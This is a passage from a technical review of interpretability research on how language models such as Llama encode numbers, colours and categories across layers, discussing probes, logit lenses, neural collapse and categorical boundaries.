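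They also trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B, using the last token of the rating prompt at layer 25. The predictions of a probe for numerical distance had a correlation of 0.92 with numerical distance and 0.39 with edit distance. Some correlation with edit distance is unavoidable because numbers that are close in value often share digits, and the two distances themselves have a correlation of 0.27.

The mixture can affect a model's decisions. Marjieh and colleagues told the models that they needed a concentration of about 785 parts per million and offered them test tubes at 685 and 791. In three-digit problems of this kind, Llama 3.1 8B chose the tube with the more similar digits 37% of the time, while GPT-4o almost never did.

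When the classifier in the periodic-table experiment made an error, it usually chose a nearby column. If edit distance dominated the middle layers, the classifier should often have confused group 2 with group 12, which differ by one inserted character. The middle layers therefore probably arrange groups by value, or by chemical similarity, rather than by written digits.

### Numbers in the prompt and numbers about to be written

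These studies seem to disagree about depth, perhaps because they mostly measured at different tokens. Zhu and colleagues found values easiest to read in the middle layers, but took most of their readings at a number already in the prompt. Lei and Cooper's classification probes, which read the last token before the model wrote its answer, did best at the end of the network.

At a number in the prompt, the token supplies the value. Early layers can combine its digits and make the result available to later positions through attention. The last layers at that position have to predict whatever follows the number, which may be "and" or a question mark, and keeping the number easy to read does little to help that prediction. Just before a numerical answer, the model first has to recall or calculate the number, and the last layers must then produce its token. We would therefore expect a number in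 the prompt to become readable early and perhaps fade in later layers, and a number in the answer to become readable late.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, found this difference within a single task. They had Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 26 layers, add three-digit numbers. By layer 5, probes could recover the individual digits of the numbers in the question with 88–100% accuracy. But at the equals sign, the first digit of the answer became readable only gradually, and accuracy levelled off at about 92% in the last four or five layers. Hidden states for different answer digits showed no clear separation at layer 15 but formed clusters around a circle by layer 25.

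A linear regression probe did poorly at every layer in this experiment, although a linear classification probe did well. Lei and Cooper found the opposite in the middle layers. The circle explains the difference, because no direction puts the ten digits in order if 9 is next to 0. Even with a perfect circle and no noise, a linear regression on the digits 0 to 9 would have an R² of only about 0.63. A layer can therefore separate numbers well but score poorly on regression, so the regression score does not simply measure an earlier stage of the same process.

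| Study | Position | What the researchers looked for | Where it was clearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Number in the prompt | Logarithm of the value | Middle layers |
| Levy and Geva | Number in the prompt | Digits | Already accurate at layer 3 |
| Cacioli | Number in the prompt | Logarithmic distances | Layer 22 or 23 of 32 |
| Sun and colleagues | Before the answer | First digit of a sum | Last 4–5 of 26 layers |
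| AlQuabeh and colleagues | Before a copied number | Main direction of variation | Layers 1–8 in five models, 18 in a sixth |
| AlQuabeh and colleagues | Before the answer | Birth years in Llama 3.1 8B | Layer 29 of 32 |
| AlQuabeh and colleagues | Before the answer | Populations in Llama 3.1 8B | Layer 9 of 32 |

The position explains much but not all of the disagreement. A copied number is available from the start of the run, so it makes sense that its structure appears early even at the position before the answer. Birth years fit the expected late pattern but populations do not. The probe for populations was weak at every depth, though, so its best layer may mean little.

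Cacioli's result is the clearest exception, since the logarithmic pattern at numbers in the prompt was strongest in late layers. Probe accuracy and the distances between hidden states can change differently, because a direction may stay readable while other directions come to dominate the distances. The late pattern may also have little to do with how the model uses the number, since comparisons changed more at early layers when Cacioli altered hidden states along a magnitude direction. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that a single sinusoidal probe can read numbers across all intermediate layers of six models, which complicates any strong claim about depth.

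### Colour, pitch, emotion and taste

Representations of things other than numbers also lose smooth structure near the output. In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) studied colours, musical pitches, emotions and tastes in several open models, including Llama 3 8B. They gave each model prompts such as "The description of the color given as #9B081A" and took the hidden state at the last token after every layer. They compared the distances between these states with human judgments of similarity.

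The match was generally weak in the early layers, best in the intermediate layers and weaker towards the end. Where the match was best, the arrangement of colours resembled the colour wheel, and pitches formed a smooth arc from low to high. Emotions, however, kept most of their structure in the later layers, the match for taste peaked early, and in Qwen3 4B the match for colour recovered briefly before declining again.

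Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, also found a decline for colour, but with an earlier peak. They compared hidden states with a standard colour space in which distance approximates perceived difference. In the two collections of colour names they tested, the match was best between layers 0 and 6 and fell by about 80% by the final layer. In smaller samples of English names, it fell by a third to two thirds. They suggest that next-token prediction rewards distinguishing between words but not preserving perceptual similarity.

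That explanation resembles Lei and Cooper's, but the classification results differ. A linear probe that separated warm from cool colours reached 96.7% accuracy at layer 6 of Mistral-7B and then became less accurate towards the output. If later layers sharpened every category, the probe should have become more accurate. However, Loyola and colleagues averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of a colour's name, because readings from the last token alone were unstable. Their results therefore mostly concern words already in the prompt, where the model was not about to write "warm" or "cool".

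Singh and Chopra read the model's representation at the last token, just before the model would describe the colour. A weaker match with human judgments there could mean that the model has lost information about colour, or that it has sharpened the colour categories. If shades of red moved closer together and further from orange, the categories would be easier to separate, but the arrangement would look less like a smooth colour wheel. Their scores compare the whole pattern of distances at once, so they cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

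## What a categorical boundary is and how its sharpness is measured

A categorical boundary is where the hidden states change from those of one class to those of the next. In the periodic table, for example, the boundary between rows 3 and 4 lies between argon, the last element of row 3, and potassium, the first of row 4. "Sharp" can mean at least four things here, and a layer that is sharp in one sense may not be sharp in the others. Lei and Cooper's evidence that later layers sharpen boundaries comes only from the accuracy of a classification probe.

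### Four measures that can disagree

A probe's accuracy depends on which side of its boundary each hidden state falls on, regardless of how far away the state is.

Class separation is the distance between classes relative to the spread within each class. A simple version divides the distance between two class means by the typical distance of a hidden state from its own class mean.

A boundary gap is extra distance between neighbouring numbers that belong to different classes. If a layer places 9 and 10 further apart than 8 and 9 or 10 and 11, and the general spacing of the numbers doesn't explain the difference, the layer stretches the number line between 9 and 10. Psychologists call the equivalent effect in people categorical perception.

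In a naming test, a researcher asks the model whether a number has one digit or two and checks whether its answer changes between 9 and 10.

A hypothetical model reads each number from 6 to 13 in two different sentences. Layer A places the numbers along a line in steps of 1, regardless of the sentence. Layer B moves the two-digit numbers two units further along, so the step from 9 to 10 is 3. Layer C does the same, but the sentence also shifts each hidden state 10 units to one side of the line or the other.

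| Imagined layer | Probe accuracy | Class separation | Step from 9 to 10 (other steps are 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 3.6 | 1 |
| B | 1.0 | 5.4 | 3 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.6 | 3 |

The probe has perfect accuracy at layer A, although 9 is as close to 10 as it is to 8. It also has perfect accuracy at layer C, where distances depend far more on the sentence than on the class, because its output need not depend on the direction in which the sentences differ. The results at all three layers are compatible with the model answering at chance when asked how many digits a number has, since its answer depends on how the rest of the network uses the information.

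Distances between hidden states can also change without affecting a linear probe's accuracy. If a layer multiplied one entry of every hidden state by 100, the probe could divide its weight for that entry by 100 and make the same predictions, but the distances would change. A rise in accuracy from one layer to the next therefore doesn't show that the classes have moved apart.

### Neural collapse

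If the spread inside each class shrinks to nothing while the class means stay apart, class separation grows without limit. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named this state neural collapse. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, they found that image classifiers approach it when training continues after error on the training data reaches zero.

*Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists the four properties of neural collapse. The last layer's representations converge to the means of their classes. The class means become equally distant from the overall mean and separated by equal angles. The output weights for each class align with that class's mean, and the network in effect picks the class with the nearest mean.

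Under complete collapse, the equal angles put every class mean at the same distance from every other. Row 2 of the periodic table would be as far from row 3 as from row 5, so the distances would no longer reflect the order of the numbers. A regression probe could still recover the row numbers, because a linear readout can assign any value to each of five equally distant points. A high R² in the last layer is therefore no evidence against collapse.

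Language models do not meet the conditions under which researchers expect collapse. As Wu and Papyan explain, the geometry with equal angles requires that the number of classes exceed the number of entries in the hidden state by at most one. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 entries and about 128,000 tokens. The classes should also be equally common, but some tokens are far more frequent than others. Training should continue well past zero error, but most language models see their training text only a few times. Finally, the same context should always lead to the same class, but in real text it can be followed by different tokens. In TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories generated by OpenAI's models, over half the texts begin with "Once upon a time", and only about three quarters of those continue with a comma. The hidden state after "time" is the same in all of these texts, so it can't sit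 at the mean for the comma and also at the means for the other tokens.

Wu and Papyan trained small language models on TinyStories, with 3.4 to 205 million weights, and looked for partial collapse. The spread inside classes fell as models grew and trained for longer, and the class means became more evenly distributed. The output weights did not align more closely with the class means. To measure the spread, they started from a standard score for each pair of classes, with σ² for the variance inside a class and μ for its mean:

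score = (σ₁² + σ₂²) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²)

When two classes have the same spread, this measure is one divided by the square of their separation. It is 0.08 for the imagined layer A, 0.03 for layer B and 2.8 for layer C, and it would be zero under complete collapse. Wu and Papyan then divided by the squared distance between the means again, to give more weight to pairs of classes that are hard to tell apart.

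That extra division makes the score depend on the overall size of the hidden states. Doubling every entry leaves the classes equally separable but cuts the modified score to a quarter. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) reports that this variant produced a spurious trend of two orders of magnitude with model size in an earlier version of the paper. The same effect could explain some of Wu and Papyan's trend, since their hidden states ranged from 64 to 1,024 entries. But they also found that measures of collapse correlated with better predictions among models that differed only in their random seeds, which a difference in size can't explain.

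Abrahao measured how far larger models are from collapse, using 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. He grouped hidden states near the output by the token that came next in Wikipedia text. In 13 of the models, 79–91% of the variance was between hidden states that preceded the same token. Differences between tokens of the same broad category made up 4–13%, and differences between categories made up 4–12%. In the remaining model, GPT-2 XL, the category means lie almost along a single line, and differences between categories make up 28% of the variance. The largest of the 14 models has about 100 times as many weights as the smallest, but Abrahao found no consistent trend with size within any family.

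The usual view of this spread is that it's unfinished collapse, which more training should remove. Abrahao argues instead that the model needs it to store information about the context. Suppose a category contains just the tokens "12" and "13". The model's preference between them is the difference between their logits:

logit of "12" − logit of "13" = (w₁₂ − w₁₃) · h

Here h is the final hidden state and each w is a token's row in the unembedding. If the context determines which number should follow, this difference must change with the context. The hidden states must then vary along w₁₂ − w₁₃, so they can't all lie at one point. For binary categories, Abrahao proves that their spread must be at least proportional to the information the context provides about which token in the category comes next.

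This explains why the category "numbers" cannot collapse before the model has chosen a number, but not why the hidden states before a single token, such as "12", differ so much. In Abrahao's tests, the spread between the mean hidden states of different tokens in a category rose with the information the context provides, with a correlation of about 0.76 after allowing for other factors. The total spread showed no such relationship, so the idea that the rest of the variance also stores context remains an interpretation.

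The classes in the final layers could therefore be far from collapse, even though Lei and Cooper found an accuracy of nearly 1.0 there. In Abrahao's main measurements of ten broad categories of tokens, the standard score was between 2.6 and 9.9, so the spread within a category was typically larger than the distance between categories. This is more like the imagined layer C than layer B. However, Abrahao did not test Llama models or group the hidden states by period.

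A model can get better at prediction without forming tighter categories. During the training of the Pythia models, the share of variance between categories peaked at 0.15–0.21 within the first thousand steps, then fell to 0.05–0.07 even as the models' predictions kept improving. The share later partly recovered in four of the six model sizes. Even for image classifiers, where neural collapse is strongest, *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that collapse on the training data may not appear on test data, and that stronger collapse in training sometimes accompanies worse test performance.

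### Why learning categories can stretch a boundary

The classic example of categorical perception comes from speech. In 1957, Liberman and colleagues found that American listeners distinguished a "ba" from a "da" more easily than two versions of "ba", even when the physical difference between the sounds was the same.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2020), in *Categorical Perception*, argue that any efficient system should develop this effect when it learns to classify uncertain inputs. Their account uses two kinds of Fisher information, which measures how much a probability distribution changes when a quantity x changes slightly. The category information F_cat measures how quickly the probability of each class changes with x. The code information F_code measures how quickly the network's internal activity changes. For two classes, with P(x) the probability of one of them and P′(x) its slope,

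F_cat(x) = P′(x)² / [P(x)(1 − P(x))]

One of their examples has two classes, represented by overlapping bell curves centred at −0.5 and 0.5, each with a variance of 0.25. F_cat is 4 at the midpoint, where the classes are equally likely, and about 0.28 at x = 1, where one class is almost certain. A small error in x can change which class seems more likely near the midpoint, but has little effect at x = 1.

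When the network has many units, the cost of imprecise coding is approximately

cost = ½ × average over x of F_cat(x) / F_code(x)

A network with limited sensitivity can lower this loss by being more sensitive where F_cat is high. A small step in x near the boundary then produces a larger change in the hidden activity, which is a boundary gap. Far from the boundary, the network can represent different inputs more similarly.

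They tested the prediction on networks that classify images. In one experiment, they gradually turned a handwritten 4 into a 9 through a series of images. Before training, neighbouring images were about equally far apart in the network's hidden layers. After training, the distances had a clear peak where the network's answer changed from 4 to 9, and the peak was more pronounced in the deeper layer. In a network trained on cats and dogs, the early layers responded to details such as a tongue sticking out, while the last hidden layer mainly separated images on opposite sides of the boundary. They also compared distances within and between classes in a 16-layer network trained on a thousand kinds of objects. The difference grew with depth but stayed flat in an untrained copy.

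In *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025), Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal extend the theory to networks with many layers. They show that minimising cross-entropy, the loss also used to train language models to predict tokens, means maximising the information that the last hidden layer carries about the classes. They also show that the stretching should be greatest where F_cat peaks, which is slightly to one side of the boundary if the classes have different spreads.

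The increase with depth resembles the sharpening that Lei and Cooper describe, and the theory explains why training on discrete outputs might produce it. But in these experiments, the network's outputs were the classes on either side of the boundary. A language model outputs tokens, so the theory predicts stretching between row 2 and row 3 only to the extent that the model must choose between "2" and "3". The theory also assumes that some inputs could belong to either class. No element lies between two rows, so the theory would have to apply to an uncertain estimate inside the model.

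### Boundaries at 10 and 100

Language models can also have a boundary gap between classes that they do not have to output. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli tested for one where numbers gain a digit, at 10 and at 100. The study covers six models with about 4 to 9 billion weights and examines how they represent numerals that they read. It compares the measured distances between hidden states with two predictions. One is the difference in logarithm, as in Cacioli's work on Weber's law. The other adds a fixed amount for pairs on opposite sides of the boundary:

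predicted distance = |log a − log b| + λ · B(a, b)

B is 1 if the boundary lies between a and b, and 0 otherwise. Cacioli set λ to 1 in advance instead of fitting it to the data. The table shows how much the added term raised the rank correlation with the measured distances, averaged over what Cacioli calls the primary layers. The last column shows whether the model could identify which numbers have one digit.

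| Model | Gain at 10 | Gain at 100 | Gain at 150 (control) | Gain at hot/cold | Names the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.023 | 0.319 | 0.017 | −0.062 | No |
| Llama 3 8B base | 0.032 | 0.305 | 0.016 | −0.069 | No usable test |
| Mistral 7B | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.042 | −0.038 | No |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.063 | 0.279 | 0.016 | −0.027 | Yes |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.035 | 0.162 | 0.012 | −0.009 | Roughly |
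| Phi 3.5 mini | 0.087 | 0.476 | 0.012 | −0.039 | No |

The boundary term improved the fit at 10 and at 100 in every primary layer of every model. At 10 the gains in correlation look small because the logarithm alone already reached a best correlation of 0.60–0.93. A regression shows the effect's size better: whether a pair crossed the boundary explained an additional 5–27% of the variance in distance, depending on the model. The step from 9 to 10 was also 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average step elsewhere. At 15, where no digit is gained, the equivalent ratio was close to 1 and the boundary term made the fit worse in all six models.

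The larger gains at 100 are harder to interpret. Cacioli points out that the step to three digits changes the length of the text and, for the tested tokenizers, the number of tokens. But Llama 3 uses one token each for 99 and 100, and its gains are still above 0.3. The gains may also be larger because the logarithm alone did poorly among the numbers from 70 to 130 (a best correlation of 0.14–0.44), which left more for a boundary term to explain.

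The change in first digit may also contribute to the gap at 100. Every number from 100 to 130 starts with 1, and none from 70 to 99 does, so a model that grouped numbers by first digit would show the gap too. The controls at 15 and 150 can't separate this effect from that of length, because neither the first digit nor the length changes there. A test at 200 would help, because 199 and 200 have different first digits but the same length. Either way, the written form of the numbers seems to matter, as Marjieh and colleagues also found when models judged how similar two numbers were.

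Cacioli tested whether meaning can create a gap without a change in form, using temperatures from −20 to 100 °C with a boundary between cold and hot at about 22 °C. The boundary term made the average fit worse in every model, as it did at an arbitrary control point of 43 °C. This counts against a purely semantic explanation of the effect at 10. It is weaker evidence that meaning never creates a boundary, because people disagree about where hot begins, as Cacioli acknowledges, and the written temperatures change in length and sign, which could hide a small effect.

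Cacioli also replaced numbers with 17 invented words, such as "glorp" and "blicket". When the prompt gave the words no order, their hidden states had no numerical arrangement and there was no gap. When the prompt listed the words in order, their hidden states showed a clear ordinal arrangement, and adding a boundary term produced gains of 0.004–0.017. These gains were about half the gain at 10 for Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen, and an eighth or less for the other models. Order in the prompt can therefore produce some of the effect, but most models show much more of it with real numerals.

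### A gap without a name

Some models had a boundary gap but could not name the classes. When asked whether a number had one digit or two, Gemma switched its answer exactly at 10, and Qwen switched at 11 or 12. Llama 3 8B Instruct never switched, and the answers of Mistral and Phi stayed near chance. Yet the boundary term at 10 improved the fit most for Phi. Cacioli also counts the Llama base model among those that had a gap but could not name the classes, which makes four. However, the base model was not trained to answer such questions, so we can conclude little from its failure.

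Naming is also the measure most easily affected by how researchers ask the question. The models had to choose between options A and B, and some preferred one letter whatever the question. Phi and the Llama base model did this even when asked which of two numbers was larger. Mistral answered that question almost perfectly in this study, but in the Weber's law study Cacioli found that it scored 50% on the same kind of comparison because it favoured one position. A model that fails to name a class may therefore have trouble with the question format rather than the class.

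Even with these doubts, the results weaken the link between categorical boundaries and outputs. The models received the numbers as input, and the task did not require them to output "one digit" or "two digits". The gap still appeared, in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, so the form of the input is enough to create a boundary. A boundary gap before a numerical answer could also come from the input, such as the digits of a number earlier in the prompt. Finding one would therefore not by itself show that the model was preparing a token.

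In the digit-count study, "every primary layer" must refer to a different range than in the study of Weber's law, where Cacioli used "primary" for layers 16 to 31 of 32, the second half of the network. Here, Cacioli describes layer 8 of Llama as early-primary, layer 16 as mid-primary and layer 27 as late. The model has 32 layers, 17 of them primary, which fits a range from layer 8 to layer 24, the middle half. Cacioli also states that the boundary term had no advantage in the early or late layers of any model.

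So the digit-count boundary is clearest in the middle layers, where Lei and Cooper found the boundaries between periods and groups to be blurred, and it fades in the later layers, where they found those boundaries to be sharp. The two findings are compatible because Cacioli measured distances at numbers the model had read, while Lei and Cooper measured accuracy just before the model would write a number. But the digit-count study isn't a second example of sharpening in later layers. The fading it found is still consistent with the output explanation, since the token after a number in the prompt doesn't have to depend on how many digits the number has.

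## Choosing one output token calls for separated classes

Lei and Cooper put the output explanation in a single sentence: later layers prepare for discrete tokens, "where clearer classification boundaries must emerge". They give no argument for the "must", but it is easy to supply one:

1. Each logit is a linear function of the final hidden state.
2. Training rewards the model for giving a high probability to the one token that comes next.
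3. If the final hidden states for 12 and 13 are close together, both states produce nearly the same logits, so the model cannot clearly favour "12" in one case and "13" in the other.
4. The last layers can therefore reduce the training loss by moving the two states apart.

Each step is roughly true of Llama models, but each has a gap.

### Gaps in the argument

Llama divides the final hidden state by its overall size before the linear unembedding computes the logits, so doubling every entry of the state doesn't change the logits. The later layers can therefore widen the gap between the logits for "12" and "13" only by changing the state's direction. Consistent with this, *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) reports that in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral and Qwen, the angle between two hidden states tracked how much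 the model's predictions differed. The lengths of the states carried information about the context that did not determine the prediction.

Training rewards confidence only where the text is predictable. The loss for a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. If "12" always follows "The atomic number of Mg is", the loss keeps falling as the probability of "12" approaches 1. But "The group of Mg is" can continue with "2", "IIA" or "the alkaline earth metals", so the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs.

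Whether two hidden states are too close depends on the unembedding. Between the state for 12 and the state for 13, the gap between the two tokens' logits changes by

(w₁₂ − w₁₃) · (h₁₂ − h₁₃)

where each w is a token's row in the unembedding and each h is a rescaled final hidden state. A small difference between the states is enough if the difference between the rows is large and points the same way. Moving the states far apart at right angles to w₁₂ − w₁₃ doesn't help at all.

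In practice, passages with close hidden states do tend to have similar next-token predictions. Haim and McNamee collected sets of 1,000 Wikipedia passages that all ended in a full stop, and compared the hidden states at that last token. The distance between two states became gradually more correlated with the difference between their predictions in deeper layers. But the passages led to predictions of every kind, so the result is only weak evidence about neighbouring numbers.

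The argument also doesn't explain why the separation should wait for the last layers. Every layer adds to the same running sum, and training adjusts all of them to reduce the loss, so a model could separate 12 from 13 at layer 40 and leave the difference in place until the end. Explaining the delay requires another premise, perhaps that sharp classes would interfere with something else the middle layers do, or that the middle layers haven't yet computed the exact value.

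### A worked example

Suppose the final hidden state has only two entries, 1 and t, where t is the model's estimate of the number. The states for different numbers then lie in order on a straight line. Let the unembedding row for the token k be (−k²/2, k). Its logit is

logit of k = k·t − k²/2

At t = 2, the tokens "1", "2" and "3" have logits of 1.5, 2 and 1.5. If these are the only tokens, "2" gets 45% of the probability and the other two get 27% each. Multiplying all the logits by 10 gives 15, 20 and 15, which raises the probability of "2" to 98.7%. The loss for a correct "2" falls from 0.79 to 0.013.

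The states are still in numerical order on a line, with equal steps between them, so a regression probe would still score an R² of 1. But the margin, the gap between the highest logit and the next, has grown from 0.5 to 5. The later layers can therefore give one token a clearly higher logit than the rest without destroying the numerical structure, and they don't need neural collapse to do it.

Without the term −k²/2, the logit would be k·t, and "3" would have the highest logit for every positive t. The hidden states can lie on a straight line, but the unembedding rows have to lie on a curve for each number to have the highest logit somewhere along that line.

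To get the factor of 10, Llama's later layers would have to make the part of the state that affects number tokens larger relative to the rest. Enlarging the whole state wouldn't work, because Llama rescales the final state.

However, a larger margin does not explain the accuracies that Lei and Cooper measured. The boundary between "2" and "3" is at t = 2.5 both before and after the multiplication, so a classifier makes the same decisions. If the true number is 2 but the model's estimate is 2.6, "3" is the most probable token in both cases, and the multiplication raises the probability of this wrong answer from 45% to 73%.

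Accuracy rises only if the errors in the estimate shrink relative to the distance between neighbouring numbers. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the readout picks the nearest whole number, an accuracy of 0.6 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.59 times that distance, and an accuracy of 0.99 to about 0.19 times. To raise accuracy from 0.6 to 0.99, the later layers would have to reduce the relative error to about a third.

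No operation on t alone can achieve this. Rounding t to the nearest whole number, for example, turns 2.6 into 3, which is still wrong. The later layers would need to use other information, such as other entries of the hidden state, earlier positions in the prompt or facts stored in their own weights. Unless the middle layers already contain the exact value in a form that the probe did not detect, the output explanation is incomplete, because it explains why training would favour an exact value at the end of the network but not how the network obtains one.

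### Number tokens keep their order

Llama's own number tokens also combine order with discreteness. The main evidence comes from Lei and Cooper, who estimated the final hidden states for "1" to "50". Ideally, each state would give a high logit only to its own token, but the unembedding has far more rows than the hidden state has entries. They therefore used the pseudoinverse of the unembedding to find the least-squares approximation.

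The linear fit to these 50 states has an R² of 0.98, which suggests that the last layer still preserves order. The fit alone is weak evidence, because Lei and Cooper describe no held-out test for it.

The distances between the states are better evidence because they involve no fitting. In Llama 3.1 70B, tokens for nearby numbers generally had nearby states, so "1" was closer to "2" than to "5". The pattern became inconsistent for numbers further apart, and "10" was closer to "40" than to "21". Perhaps 10 and 40 are close because they share a final digit, as they would be if numbers were arranged on a circle by their units digit.

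These calculated states describe the unembedding, and the model may never produce them exactly. The evidence from real hidden states is the high R² of the regression probes in the last layer. The t-SNE map of layer 80 also shows the elements roughly in a line by atomic number, though such maps are only suggestive.

### Prompts that do not lead to the number

If later layers prepare the next token, they should treat a number differently when the model isn't about to write it. Lei and Cooper tested this by comparing direct prompts, such as "The atomic number of Al is", with questions, such as "What is the atomic number of Al?". A model usually begins its reply to a question with a word like "The" rather than the number.

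They trained regression probes at the last token of each prompt, for five numerical properties in three models. At each layer from 60% of the depth to the end, they subtracted the R² for questions from the R² for direct prompts. This difference grew significantly with depth in 12 of the 15 combinations of property and model. They measured the trend with Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise. The median was 0.55, which means that the deeper of two randomly chosen layers has the larger difference about 78% of the time. The difference grew more slowly in the larger models.

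The output explanation predicts the direction of the result, but the statistical significance is probably overstated. Neighbouring layers share most of their running sum, so a trend test that treats them as independent gives significant results too easily. The prompts also differ in more than the next token. At the question mark, the model could put off recalling the number until it has written "The atomic number of Al is".

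Lei and Cooper also tested whether a probe could read a property the prompt did not mention, such as the group number from a prompt about the atomic number. They used pairs of properties with no direct linear relationship. Around the middle of the network, the probes did surprisingly well, and better than probes at the element's own token, which comes before the prompt mentions any property. From 60% of the depth onwards, the unmentioned property became steadily harder to read relative to the mentioned one. This trend was significant in 14 of 15 cases, with a median τ of 0.77.

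A number comes next in both sets of prompts here, so the later layers have to produce a discrete token in both. The number that fades is the one the model isn't about to write. This supports the view that later layers specialise in the coming token, but it doesn't show that discreteness is the reason.

The model may not have lost the unmentioned property either. An element's atomic number determines its group, so a final state that identifies "12" still contains the information that magnesium is in group 2. But if the final states lay on a line in order of atomic number, a linear regression on position along that line would predict almost nothing about the group, with an R² of about 0.002 for the first 50 elements.

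A related test in the 70B model supports the same conclusion. Lei and Cooper fitted linear maps from the hidden states for one property to those for another. The maps scored high in the early layers, which Lei and Cooper attribute to the shared wording of the prompts. After that, the maps worked best in the middle layers and then became worse. The middle layers seem to hold related facts in a common arrangement that is lost in the later layers. This could be the missing explanation for why separation comes late, if sharp classes for one property would disturb the arrangement that links it to others, but no one has shown that they would.

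Both prompt tests used only regression. For group in particular, confusing neighbouring columns barely lowers R², so a large fall means that even the rough value has become hard to read. The tests show that later layers keep a number readable when the model is about to write it, but not that those layers separate 12 from 13 for that purpose.

### The space before the number

All of this assumes that the number is the next token after a direct prompt. If the prompts ended in "is", as they appear in Lei and Cooper's article, the next token for a Llama 3 model was the same token, a space, after nearly all 550 prompts for a property.

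The output explanation would have trouble accounting for this. The final layer's hidden state at a given position is used only to predict the next token. Later positions can attend to what earlier layers computed at that position, but only the unembedding reads the final layer's output. If a space came next for every group, near-perfect classification of groups in that state would have no purpose.

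The separation could still be left over from layers somewhat before the last, which might separate the groups for use at the following position. It might then remain in the running sum. This problem does not arise if the prompts ended in a space, as in the preprint. Probing at both the "is" and the space would show how much the next token matters.

### When the number becomes the top candidate

The logit lens tests the output explanation more directly, but training doesn't require the middle layers to use the output format. *LLM Microscope* (2025) describes the resulting mismatch between their hidden states and the unembedding. Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens, which adds a translation step for each layer. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) explains that training this step to bring the layer's predictions as close as possible to the model's final ones gives a less biased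 view of the middle layers.

Lei and Cooper applied both lenses and found that the correct number ranked highly only in the later layers. The mismatch therefore doesn't fully explain why the number appears late in the logit lens, unless the tuned lens also translates numbers badly.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, found that the answer emerges even later in arithmetic. They gave GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open model with 44 layers, prompts such as "Please calculate 143 + 81 =". No answer exceeded 520, so each was a single token. On the larger sums, number tokens appeared among the ten most probable candidates from about layer 9, but the top candidate was a number only in layer 44. The correct answer began to climb around layers 35 to 40 and made its final jump in the last layer.

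On sums with numbers below 100, however, the correct answer appeared as early as layer 26 and was the top candidate by about layers 32 to 34. The model had to output a single number token for these sums too. That requirement cannot explain why the answer was ready about ten layers sooner, so the difficulty of the sum must also matter.

*MechLens* (Gao, 2026) is a wider survey and gives higher figures, but they are harder to interpret. It applied the logit lens to 817 questions that test whether models repeat common misconceptions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first token of the correct answer didn't reach the top ten in any layer before the last for 85.9% of the questions. The figure was 71% for Llama 3.1 8B and 27% for Mistral 7B. A tuned lens gave nearly the same result for Qwen, 85.7%.

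But Gao's count combines answers that reach the top ten late with answers that don't reach it even in the last layer. There may be many of the second kind, since the three models identified the correct answer in only about a fifth of the questions when they had to choose from a list. This also makes the agreement between the two lenses less informative, because both would miss an answer that the model doesn't have.

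Gao's comparison with sentiment labeling is more useful. When Qwen labeled the sentiment of a text, the correct label appeared before the last layer in 99.5% of cases. A model can apparently reach a discrete answer well before the last layer when the alternatives are few and clearly different, as with metals and non-metals in the periodic-table study.

The model may also separate classes and convert them into an output token at different depths. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan reports that probes on Llama 3 8B could decode the digits of a sum almost perfectly at layers before the correct token reliably ranked first. If the classes are already distinct at those layers, the last layers have to translate them into output, which is a different task from separating them further.

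### Neurons that raise and lower tokens

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) gives a more general account of what late layers do. It proposes four stages of inference, based on a study of GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models. The earliest layers combine tokens into words and names. The next layers build up features of the text but make little progress towards a prediction. From about the halfway point, the model converts these features into candidates for the next token. The last few layers then adjust the candidates' probabilities, a stage the paper calls residual sharpening.

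Part of their evidence comes from individual neurons in the feedforward networks. They multiplied a neuron's output weights by the unembedding to calculate how the neuron changes every token's logit. Prediction neurons strongly raise the logits of a small set of tokens, and suppression neurons strongly lower them. Prediction neurons begin to appear around the middle of the network and are most common at about 85% of its depth. In the final layers, suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons.

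Lad and colleagues did not examine numbers, so we can only guess how this would work for them. Prediction neurons might raise the probabilities of "11", "12" and "13" together, and suppression neurons might then lower those of "11" and "13". But suppression neurons may mostly remove unrelated words instead. Lad and colleagues also averaged over many tokens, and they warn that the stages overlap and that particular processes, such as recalling a fact, may proceed differently.

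Residual sharpening also differs from the sharpening that Lei and Cooper describe. Lad and colleagues measured how concentrated the next-token probabilities were, and in the worked example that concentration depends on the margin. Lei and Cooper measured how often a probe picked the right class. A model's probabilities can become more concentrated without its predictions becoming more accurate.

The last layers do not always concentrate probability on a single token. In some Pythia models, the predictions became less certain near the final layer. Lad and colleagues suggest that the final layers were correcting overconfidence, which is reasonable for a model whose training rewards accurate probabilities.

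Looped models provide a further test because they run the same block of layers several times before producing a token. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compared four looped models with ordinary ones and found that each pass through the block broadly repeated the stages of an ordinary model. On multiple-choice science questions, linear probes did best around the middle of a pass, while the logit lens became more accurate towards the end.

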